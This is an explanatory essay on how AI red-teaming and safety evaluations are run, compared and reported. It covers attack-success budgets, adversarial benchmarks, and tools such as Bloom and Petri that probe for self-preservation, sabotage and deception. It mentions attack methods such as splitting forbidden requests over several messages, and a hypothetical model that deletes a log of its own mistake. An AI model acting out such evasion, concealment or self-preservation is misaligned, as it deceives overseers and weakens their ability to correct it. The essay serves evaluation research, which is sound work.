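Giving two human red teams the same number of tries doesn't make them equal. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises. Some companies chose experts, who generally had more time and sometimes had access to models without safeguards. Others used crowdworkers with strict time limits. In some exercises, crowdworkers kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones could go untested. Such a team might find many failures only because one weakness was easy to exploit.

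The written instructions also matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, required expertise and time limits. They then varied only the instructions, keeping the attacking model, its search method and the judge the same. They adapted five real sets of instructions to three types of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. They ran 100 attacks with each version on each of five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

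The attacker succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were in between. It also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they defined the harm. A smaller test with a more advanced model as both attacker and target showed the same patterns.

The evidence about examples, definitions and length is weaker than the number of attacks suggests, because these features varied across only five original texts, which also differed in other ways. The attacker was also an AI following instructions written for people, so human testers might respond differently. But two exercises that report the same attacker, budget and judge could clearly get different results because of their instructions, so testers should publish the instructions too.

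The *stopping rule* can distort a success rate even if everything else stays the same. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, and some teams stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of tries. A team that first succeeds on its fifth try reports 20%, and a team that first succeeds on its 200th try reports 0.5%. These teams report about 4.65% on average, more than four times the true rate. Teams that decide in advance to make 200 tries and count all the successes get 1% on average.

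When software does the attacking, its version matters as much as the tested model's. Gray Swan designed Shade to keep improving, with help from human experts. If next year's Claude is tested against a stronger Shade, an unchanged success rate could hide a real improvement in the model. A lower success rate could also suggest an improvement that isn't real, because an attacker developed mostly against older models may be poorly suited to a new one.

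### When the search finds nothing

CSET (2025) warns that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't guarantee that there is none. If a second team finds a failure where the first found none, the first team's report that it searched and found nothing is still accurate, but anyone who took it to mean that the model was safe was wrong.

The second team can match the first team's hours, skills, access, tools, instructions and stopping rule if the first team recorded them. If the second team also finds nothing, we can be somewhat more confident in the model. The added confidence is small if both teams were likely to overlook the same things, for instance because they trained together or read the same research.

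Testers can make a clean result more informative by measuring how often the red team misses weaknesses. They could plant ten weaknesses in a model and include it in the team's work without saying which model has them. If the team finds eight, its estimated miss rate is 20%. At that rate, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the real model had one weakness of this kind should lower that to about 17% after a clean search. With only ten planted weaknesses, however, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test also doesn't measure how often the team misses kinds of weakness that nobody thought to plant.

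CSET recommends a simpler control: also testing the model without its safeguards. If the team can't get dangerous help from the unguarded version, failing to get it from the guarded one is no evidence that the safeguards work.

If two teams find failures, the overlap between their lists can indicate how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 distinct failures, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so if it is equally good at finding the rest, its 10 are half of all the failures. That gives an estimated total of 20, of which the teams have found 16 and missed 4. If some failures are easier for both teams to find than others, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

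### Repeating an elicitation effort

Elicitation supports the same kinds of claim, but about abilities instead of weaknesses. A transcript can show that a model completed a task, and a success rate shows how often it does so with a particular set-up. If nobody gets the model to succeed, we know only that these testers couldn't get it to succeed with the effort they made.

A second team could check the score by rerunning the first team's finished set-up, with the same prompts, tools and fine-tuned weights. It could also start again from the original model and spend the same number of working hours, which would show how much the score depends on who did the work. The finished set-up is much easier to repeat, but it isn't necessarily a fair test of a different model, because the first team adapted it to the strengths and mistakes of the original.

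Suppose a team spends a week on an old model and gets a score of 40%, then spends eight weeks on a new model and gets 50%. If the new model scored 41% after the first week, nearly all of the apparent progress came from the extra work. Testers can avoid this confusion by recording the score at set points, such as after one day, one week and four weeks. If the score is still rising at the end, more work would probably raise it further. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, although someone could still find a better method.

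Equal hours don't make the comparison completely fair either, because the team may have learned a lot from the old model before it starts on the new one. If the old model is still available, the team can try its new methods on that model too.

Testers also need to record which safeguards were active. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes maximal capability evaluations, which measure the most a model can do before developers add safeguards, from safeguard evaluations, which measure the remaining risk once safeguards are in place. The first may involve fine-tuning and special software, while the second relies mainly on prompts. A low score in a safeguard evaluation may therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

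### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. The standard's first version has 28 criteria, in six groups, for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. The middle column of the table summarizes the standard, and the right-hand column adds what would be needed to address the problems described above.

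| Group | What STREAM requires | What red-teaming also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger and type of attacker; what different scores would mean; a sample item and answer | How testers chose what to attack |
| Items and grading | Number and format of items; origin of the answer key; who or what graded, how, and checks on the grading | A definition of success; the judge's error rates for each model |
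| Elicitation | Model version; active safeguards and attempts to get around them; prompts, tools, fine-tuning and limits | Testers' skills, hours and instructions; the attacker's version; the stopping rule |
| Performance | Average or best score; margin of error; number of runs; results under other conditions | Success rates at several budgets; a log of failed tries |
| Baseline | Human results and how testers obtained them, or another comparison with reasons | The same search on an older or unguarded model |
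| Interpretation | Conclusions; what would disprove them; forecasts; time for review; disagreements | Evidence that the search can find known weaknesses |

STREAM gives a developer full, half or no credit for each criterion. A list of elicitation methods is enough for half credit, but full credit requires a detailed description, including token or time limits and sampling settings. Developers can leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent party that vouches for them in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full credit for an honest description of a bad test.

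*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which predate the standard. None of the three reports included a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or the conditions that would disprove its conclusions.

Reed and colleagues also give an example of how much such details can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models choose one answer, so a reader of its report would have seen no progress. The test's designers recommend a harder version in which models have to find all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

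For red-teaming, the recommendations are less exact. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for disclosing the details of an exercise, and examples of harmful behavior had been published for only three of the six exercises they studied. They drew up questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. These cover the model version, the danger, the team's expertise and possible blind spots, its resources and instructions, what it found and what it is withholding. One question is whether someone else could reproduce the activity. In 2026, Feffer and colleagues added that testers should disclose their instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions.

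CSET makes recommendations in four areas:

- On measurement, it suggests comparing guarded and unguarded models, and measuring how much a prompt has to change to get past different versions.
- On scope, it favors testing whole systems and repeating exercises regularly.
- On transparency, it wants outsiders to be able to assess an exercise, and a body such as NIST to collect good practices.
- On incentives, it considers legal liability and narrower rules for particular harms.

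These are sensible aims, but an auditor couldn't use them to mark a report item by item as with STREAM.

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a better basis for comparing rates. They ask testers to define what they are measuring, compare only rates that measure the same thing, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy for each model and attack method. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws on computer security in calling for standard templates for reporting flaws, which would mainly help testers replay known failures. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends adopting computer security's reporting culture and explains that the agreed rules for an exercise affect what testers find.

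### What developers publish

Developers' system cards meet these standards unevenly. VentureBeat compared the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI published benchmark scores for resistance to hidden instructions, but didn't break them down by the agent's type of work or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google described improvements over its earlier models, but didn't give success rates for each type of work or repeated attempts.

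Hours of testing can't replace those figures. OpenAI's original GPT-5 card reported more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers, an average of roughly 12 hours each. These totals don't show whether a few specialists worked most of those hours, or how many tries it took to find a failure.

Anthropic's figures are more useful, but the budgets change from one card to the next. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% after 15 tries in a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This comparison is meaningful because both models had the same budget in the same test. The 2.0% should not be compared with Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten tries, since the number of tries differs and the benchmark apparently does too.

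Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is much stronger evidence than no successful attacks in 14. If the 129 were a random sample of similar scenarios, we could be 95% confident that the same attacker would succeed in at most about 2.3% of them. A better attacker might still succeed in many of them.

### How far a fixed search procedure helps

Testers can make adaptive results much more comparable by fixing the attacker's version, the instructions, the starting points, the number of tries, the stopping rule and the judge. Anthropic came close to this in an automated audit of Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models. It gave another Claude model, the auditor, about 600 starting instructions, ran each three times per tested model, and used the same model to score every conversation. It could then publish averages with margins of error, as with a fixed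 suite. The conversations still differed because the auditor reacted to what each model did.

Such an average measures how well a model resists one particular attacker, and a second team with the same attacker should get about the same figure. Two models could rank differently against another attacker, just as they can with another harness. Testers can check for this by using several attackers from different companies. When Anthropic ran a public version of its audit to compare its models with those of other companies, it used two auditing models and three scoring models.

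The procedure also has to change as attackers improve. A search that was demanding last year may find nothing this year because its attacker is out of date, and that result is as uninformative as a perfect score on a saturated suite. If testers upgrade the attacker, they need a bridging run in which the old and new versions attack several of the same models while all of them are still available.

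Human red teams are much harder to hold constant, because their members learn, leave and perform better in some weeks than others. Two human searches with equal budgets can support a claim that one model is much easier to break than another, especially if several teams test both models in random order. A difference of a few points between single exercises by different teams is very weak evidence that the models differ.

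## Combining a stable core with adaptive probing

Testers can compare models and look for new failures in one program, as long as they keep the two kinds of results separate. The program has a *core*, a fixed set of items that every model takes under the same rules, and a *probing stage*, in which testers look for failures in whatever way seems promising. When testers prepare the next version of the core, they turn some of these failures into new items and keep enough old items as anchors to put both versions on one scale.

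The core and the probing support different decisions. If last year's best model solved 50% of the core and this year's solves 62%, models have improved at that kind of task. If probing shows that a model will write working ransomware when someone spreads the request over six messages, the developer has something to fix, whatever the model scored on the core. Combining the two results into one number would hide both facts. The number of problems that probing finds doesn't belong on a trend line, since a rise from five to twelve could just mean that the testers got better.

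*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a small version of this arrangement for an AI system used in education. The team first included random samples of real cases in its tests, but true failures were too rare to affect the results, so it switched to synthetic prompts modelled on problems users had reported. It also kept its user-feedback channel open to catch kinds of failure that the prompts didn't cover.

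### How discovered failures distort a comparison

Turning failures found in one model into test items can make that model look worse than another that is no safer. Suppose models A and B each fail 10% of a large population of prompts. Testers search for prompts on which A fails, collect 100, and give them to B. B might fail only 40, so it looks much safer than A. If the testers had collected 100 of B's failures instead, A might have failed only 40 and looked safer than B.

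The distortion can even reverse the true ranking. If B failed 20% of the population, twice A's rate, it might fail 60 of the 100 prompts and still look safer than A.

It can also create the appearance of progress. Suppose next year's model C also fails 10% of the population, but only 40 of A's 100 prompts. A chart of results on those prompts would show the failure rate falling from 100% to 40%, even though the population failure rate hadn't changed.

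The size of the effect depends on how many failures the models share, and there is little good evidence about that. *AdversaBench* (2026) took 15 prompts that had made a small Llama model fail and tried them on another about eight times as large. A preliminary review found that a substantial fraction also made the larger model fail, but the paper gives no rate.

Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the distortion directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four existing language tests and used an algorithm to remove the questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. They did this with 18 adversaries. On one test, where guessing gives about 33%, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, no model scored above 45%.

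The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. A model with the same base as the adversary usually fell several places and never rose. Some of the changes in rank were probably noise, because the filtered scores were so close together, but noise would not consistently lower the models that shared the adversary's base. These models were small by today's standards, so the exact size of the drops may not carry over to current models.

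A search for failures also collects faulty items. Suppose 5% of candidate items have a wrong answer key or a missing instruction, so every model fails them, and a good model fails 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, the model fails 50 faulty items and 95 sound ones, so about a third of its failures come from the testers' mistakes. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), which repairs tests of chip-design code, found that roughly 5% to 10% of the tasks were ambiguous, but a large fraction of the tasks that models always failed were flawed. Phang and colleagues likewise found that filtering kept a disproportionate share of the questions whose answers people disagreed about.

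### Making promoted items fairer

One remedy is to search against several models at once. If testers give 1,000 random prompts to both A and B and keep every prompt that at least one of them fails, they might keep 160: 40 that both fail, 60 that only A fails and 60 that only B fails. A and B each fail 100 of the 160, so neither looks safer. The testers discard only prompts that both models pass, so the selection can't favor either.

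This protects only the models used to select the prompts. If model C also fails 100 of the 1,000 prompts, some of those will be prompts that A and B both pass, which the testers will have discarded. C might then fail only 60 of the remaining 160 and look safer than A and B.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this rule to build *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan. They started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for bias, they repeatedly left one model out of the selection and tested it on the questions selected using the other six. Most held-out models scored within 3 points of the average of the other six, which the researchers interpret as almost no bias.

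The paper's own figures suggest that models not used to select the questions get an advantage. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the held-out models, answered 66.2% of the full set correctly, so it failed about 900 questions. Selecting questions with the other six models removed about 190 of those failures and none of the six models' own. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not among the paper's seven models, trailed gemma-4-31B by 1.9 points on the full set but tied with it on the selected questions. Selecting with seven models produces much less bias than searching one model alone, but still enough to matter in a close comparison.

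Testers should therefore exclude the source models when they compare scores on promoted items, and may need to exclude related models too. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar benchmark, tested the effect of ignoring each selecting model's choices in turn. The effect on models from OpenAI and Google was negligible, but the paper still advises caution about the grammar scores of the selecting models and others from the same families. Such checks need many models to be informative. In a similar check by *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical-safety benchmark, the interval for the difference between model groups was wide, from 0.03 to 2.11.

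Testers can also *resample around each discovery*. They describe the situation in which the model failed, write new items that fit the description, and keep every valid item whether or not the model fails it. Suppose model A failed a task by deleting a log of its own mistake. The testers write 20 tasks with different logs, mistakes and instructions, and A fails 12 (60%) while model B fails 9 (45%). These rates are fairer than 100% and 40% because the testers no longer keep only A's failures. But they still chose the situation because A failed in it, so they also need situations in which other models failed.

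Even on the original prompts, testers should run A again before recording a score. Suppose A always fails 5% of the prompts and fails each of another 50% one time in ten. About half of 100 collected failures will be on prompts A usually passes, so on a second run A will fail only about 55 of the 100.

A leaderboard winner's score is typically too high for the same reason, as *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) confirmed. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) avoids this by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half.

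### Dynabench and its rounds

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried to make finding new model failures part of a benchmark. *Dynabench* introduced a website where people wrote examples to fool a language model and saw its answer immediately. Other people then checked whether the model was wrong. The examples formed a *round*, and the next round targeted a stronger model, often trained on the earlier rounds.

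The first four tasks produced almost 268,000 examples. According to the human checkers, the share that fooled the target model ranged from 33% for judging whether one sentence follows from another to 44% for detecting hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn that these rates aren't necessarily comparable between tasks, because the target models and writing tools differed.

*Dynabench* (2021) says that comparing results on a changing benchmark is probably the main hurdle to its adoption. The paper partly accepts this problem, as translation researchers accept that scores from different years' contests can't be compared. It also recommends testing models on all earlier rounds and on good static tests, possibly giving recent rounds more weight. According to *Dynatask* (2022), the Dynabench platform later let task owners upload models and evaluate each one on all the task's datasets. This is close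 to keeping a fixed core of tests and adding new ones to it from adaptive rounds.

Its weak point is the selection bias described above. Phang and colleagues tested models on examples from an earlier project that Dynabench built on. In two of that project's rounds, the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. Most models did about as well as guessing on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. The rounds were therefore unfair to RoBERTa-Large, though they were hard for nearly every model. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several models as targets and mixing the adversarial examples with ordinary ones, so that a test covers both the worst case and the average.

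### Replacing a sixth of the questions every month

*LiveBench* (2024) renews its questions to limit contamination. It draws them from recent sources such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and grades answers automatically against objective solutions. Its second monthly update replaced 132 of its 1,000 questions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record-breaking performance, reports that LiveBench usually replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, and so the whole benchmark roughly every six months.

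Replacing a sixth of the questions each month makes neighboring months easy to compare, because they share the other five-sixths. The January and July tests may share none. Suppose each month's new questions are 12 points harder than the ones they replace. A model that scored 70% in January would lose 2 points a month and score 58% in July, without any change in its ability. The maintainers can avoid this by running the old models on the new questions, or by linking one month to the next through the shared questions, though the error grows with each link.

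A yearly core with many anchors is better for tracking long trends, while monthly renewal protects more against leaks. LiveBench also doesn't replace probing, because its new questions are chosen by the date of their source rather than in response to an unexpected weakness in a model.

### Hidden prompts and calibrated banks

Suites for safety behavior can also divide their prompts between a public set, which developers use for practice, and a hidden set, which determines the official score. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) introduced the first version of an AI risk and reliability benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its co-authors include people from Meta, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. Who can see the hidden prompts matters a great deal when companies help build a benchmark that may test their own products.

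The public and hidden sets are most useful if testers draw both at random from the same pool. As with old and new items, a clear gap between a model's results on the two then suggests that its developer trained on the public prompts or similar material. The hidden set is useful only while its prompts stay secret, and it can't reveal a kind of failure that those prompts don't cover.

A *calibrated item bank* reduces the number of core items that testers need to run, which is a large saving when each item is a hacking task that runs for hours. In the simple model of computerized adaptive testing, an item that a test-taker solves with probability p provides information equal to p(1 − p), and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information. An item that the AI model has an even chance of solving provides 0.25, while one that it solves 95%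 of the time provides about 0.05. To reach a standard error of 0.3, testers need about 45 items of the first kind or about 234 of the second.

However, the best models will all receive the same few hard items, so those items will leak or saturate sooner than the rest. The method also depends on each item having the same difficulty rating for all models, which may not be true of models with different strengths. A bank is therefore suitable for frequent checks during training, with the full core reserved for official results. As with the hidden prompts, the testers still need a probing stage, because the bank covers only weaknesses they already know about.

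### Bloom and Petri

Tests of model behavior take a long time to develop and can soon go out of date, so Anthropic has released two tools that generate them automatically. Petri explores a model's behavior broadly, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behavior occurs.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage process. The user provides a *seed*, a file that describes the behavior to test for and contains the settings and any examples. An AI model first works out what to look for, then invents scenarios that might bring out the behavior. Next, an AI model plays the user and supplies any tool results while the tested model responds. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

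Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, including self-preservation and sabotage, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior. To check the method, they compared ordinary models with versions secretly instructed to behave oddly, using ten different odd behaviors. Bloom distinguished the two in nine cases. In the tenth, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. The judge's scores also agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts, with a correlation of 0.86.

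A recorded seed makes the procedure repeatable but doesn't freeze the items. The same seed can produce different scenarios on each run, and the conversations depend on what the tested model says. If a model's true rate is 30%, its measured rate over 300 independent conversations has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Two equally good models could therefore differ by about 7 points by chance, because they weren't tested on any of the same items.

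The choice of AI model to run the test matters too. For one of the odd behaviors, the gap between the instructed and ordinary versions was only 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 ran the test, but about 6 points with other models. Changing how much the evaluating model reasoned also changed the ranking of four Claude models on a test of bias towards themselves, although the same model remained the least biased. Bloom has a static mode that gives every model the same prompts, but only for conversations with a single question. For longer conversations, the core could fix the scenario, the opening message and the version of the evaluating model, though the later messages would still vary.

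Petri is less suitable as a core. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) described its first results as "not a definitive benchmark". It tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions. As in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditing model carried out each instruction and could go back and try a different approach. Five models served as both auditors and judges in every combination, partly to limit the effect of any one model's bias. There was slight evidence that some judges favored models from their own family.

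Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions, for a total of 181. It explains that a model's absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions could bring out the behavior being scored, which is "largely arbitrary". Suppose 20 of the original 111 could bring out deception, and a model scores 0.5 on those and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.09. If none of the 70 new ones concerns deception, the average falls to 0.055, almost 40% lower, although the model's behavior hasn't changed. Scores from the two versions therefore need to be plotted as separate lines on a trend chart or compared only on the shared instructions.

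Anthropic also rewrote many of the shared instructions to make the scenarios more realistic. This reduced signs that models recognized the test, but several models also took less initiative, probably because the temptations had become easier to miss. Making scenarios more realistic can therefore make models appear to have improved even when they haven't changed.

Anthropic recommends trying draft instructions on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find out whether a scenario works. But if testers keep the instructions that make an older model misbehave, newer models will seem to have improved more than they have. Petri 2.0 reports that recent models do better than their predecessors on most measures. Some of that gain could come from the choice of instructions, though nobody has measured how much.

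Petri and Bloom can be combined much as the hybrid design requires. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to find a behavior and then Bloom to measure how common it is, which amounts to resampling around a discovery. Anthropic has since integrated Bloom into Petri's third version. Mitchell (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, that the company had also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. An independent owner is useful because someone has to decide which discoveries become permanent test items, and a company has an interest in leaving out the worst discoveries about its own model.

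### A year in a testing program

The plan below is for a government institute that tests the hacking ability of about a dozen models a year. The sizes are illustrative, and a biology program would need different sizes because its items are harder to grade.

| Part | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main section of the core | 300 tasks, five attempts each | Comparing models and tracking the trend |
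| Anchors | 220 of the 300, kept in the next version | Linking the two versions |
| Renewed items | 80 a year | Replacing tasks that are faulty, leaked or too easy |
| Known-failures section | 40 tasks from 10 discoveries | Checking whether known weaknesses persist |
| Probing | Two teams for three weeks per major model | Finding new failures |

In the earlier example with shared items, 300 tasks were about enough to distinguish two models five points apart. If half of the 220 anchors are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and their shifts vary as much as in the linking example, the link has a standard error of about 0.03, or less than three weeks of progress. With ten anchors, the standard error is about two months of progress.

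*During the year*, the core stays frozen. The institute runs every new model on it, about 20,000 attempts in all, and the two teams probe the major releases. They work separately, so the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. They also try each discovery on at least three models from different companies. If they find something serious, they tell the developer immediately, without waiting for the next version.

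In the autumn, the institute decides which discoveries to promote to the stable core. Suppose the teams have found 30 distinct failures. The institute drops any that don't recur in ten fresh runs, that two outside experts consider faulty, or that no grader can score reliably, which leaves ten. For each of these, staff who haven't seen the models' results write 20 variants. The institute freezes four at random and keeps the other 16 secret. Each item's record lists the models in which the teams first found the failure.

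The 40 promoted tasks stay in the known-failures section, which has its own score, for their first year. A model tends to pass or fail all four variants of a situation together, so the section provides little more than ten independent observations. A model's score could have a standard error of up to 16 points, which is small enough to show whether a weakness has largely disappeared but too large to rank similar models. After a year, enough new models have taken the tasks for the institute to estimate the tasks' difficulty without using the source models. The tasks can then move to the main section as half of its 80 renewed items. The other half are new tasks that the institute wrote to the original plan without searching for model failures.

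*In December*, the institute runs at least five models of different strengths on both versions and publishes the link between their scores. A new version should come early if the best model solves 80% of the main section, if reviewers find faults in more than 5% of the tasks, or if there is good evidence of a leak. Comparing scores on the 40 newly written tasks with scores on the old ones provides a rough check for leaks, but for a model that solves about half the tasks, the gap would have to be about 17 percentage points to clearly exceed chance.

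The trigger based on scores matters because models can improve a lot between scheduled updates. Huang and colleagues adjusted the difficulty of their questions so that the seven models used to select them scored between 47% and 75%. Six weeks later, 22 of the 108 models on the leaderboard had scores above 75%, and the best had 91.6%. The seven were all open-weight models, which usually trail the best commercial ones, so selecting questions with stronger models might have kept the test useful for longer.

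The institute publishes two reports. The core report gives each model's score with its margin of error, the link to earlier versions, the test conditions and the full text of retired items that are safe to release. The probing report describes the search effort and gives the number of discoveries, how serious they were, how many the institute promoted and why it rejected the others. Neither report uses the number of discoveries to rank models. If a model scores below a danger threshold on the core but probing shows it has the dangerous capability, the institute treats it as dangerous.

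### Cost, attention and hazard

One objection to combining a stable core with adaptive probing is that running both costs twice as much as running one. Kiela and colleagues report that an ordinary example for a crowdsourced language test cost between $0.50 and $0.64 to write and check, while one from a project in which people tried to fool a model cost about $1.00. They expect the price to rise as models get harder to fool. In later rounds of that project, fewer than one attempt in ten succeeded.

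Hacking tasks cost far more than a dollar, so these figures show only that looking for failures adds substantially to the price of an item. But the hybrid avoids some duplication. The core runs mostly by itself once built, and discoveries from probing supply half of its renewed items. The probing teams can also start from odd behavior in the core's transcripts. Automatic tools helped Gupta and colleagues create their four sets of tests in only a few days, although people still have to check that such tests measure what they are meant to. An institute that can't afford both parts in full would do better to shrink the core's yearly renewal than to drop probing, because it uses the core mainly to detect large changes.

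Another worry is that companies will focus on improving their models' scores on the core and neglect everything else. They can now automate this. Anthropic had Claude train other models, without human direction, to improve their results on several public benchmarks of alignment failures. This method was meant to make models safer, and may well do so, but it could also produce models that behave well mainly on the benchmarks.

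Some evidence suggests that this problem is smaller than critics fear, at least for capability tests. Ho and colleagues split benchmarks into those that at least one leading company had publicly reported and those that none had, then estimated each model's ability from each group. They compared the gap between the two estimates with the gaps they got by splitting the benchmarks at random. They found no statistically significant sign that developers had optimized for the reported benchmarks or reported scores selectively. The test could have missed a modest effect, and safety suites could be different.

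The hybrid design lets testers check whether a developer has fixed a weakness they discovered. If a later model passes the four frozen variants of a discovery but fails many of the 16 secret ones, its developer has probably fixed only the examples. It would also help to protect the probing budget, so that nobody can spend it on more runs of the core when a deadline approaches.

The hardest discoveries to handle are those too dangerous to put in a fixed test suite and share, like the pathogen transcript mentioned earlier. Wong warns that as models become more capable, safety datasets will have to involve higher stakes, which could shut most academics out of the research.

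Testers can sometimes add a test for a weakness to the public suite without including the dangerous content. For example, if a trick works by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, the public test can use the same trick to extract a secret password that the model has been told to protect. This substitute is imperfect because a model may protect a password less reliably than instructions for a weapon. The institute would therefore need to keep a few real cases in a secure set and periodically check whether models that resist the harmless version also resist the real one.

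If a model discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, the testers should report it to the software's maintainers and wait for a repair before turning it into a test item. By then the flaw may be public, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it. The testers could instead build a new program with a flaw of the same kind, which would also protect the item from contamination. Some biological discoveries may be too dangerous to keep even in a secure copy. In those cases, the institute should record that the failure occurred, tell the developer and accept that the next version of the suite will not test for it.
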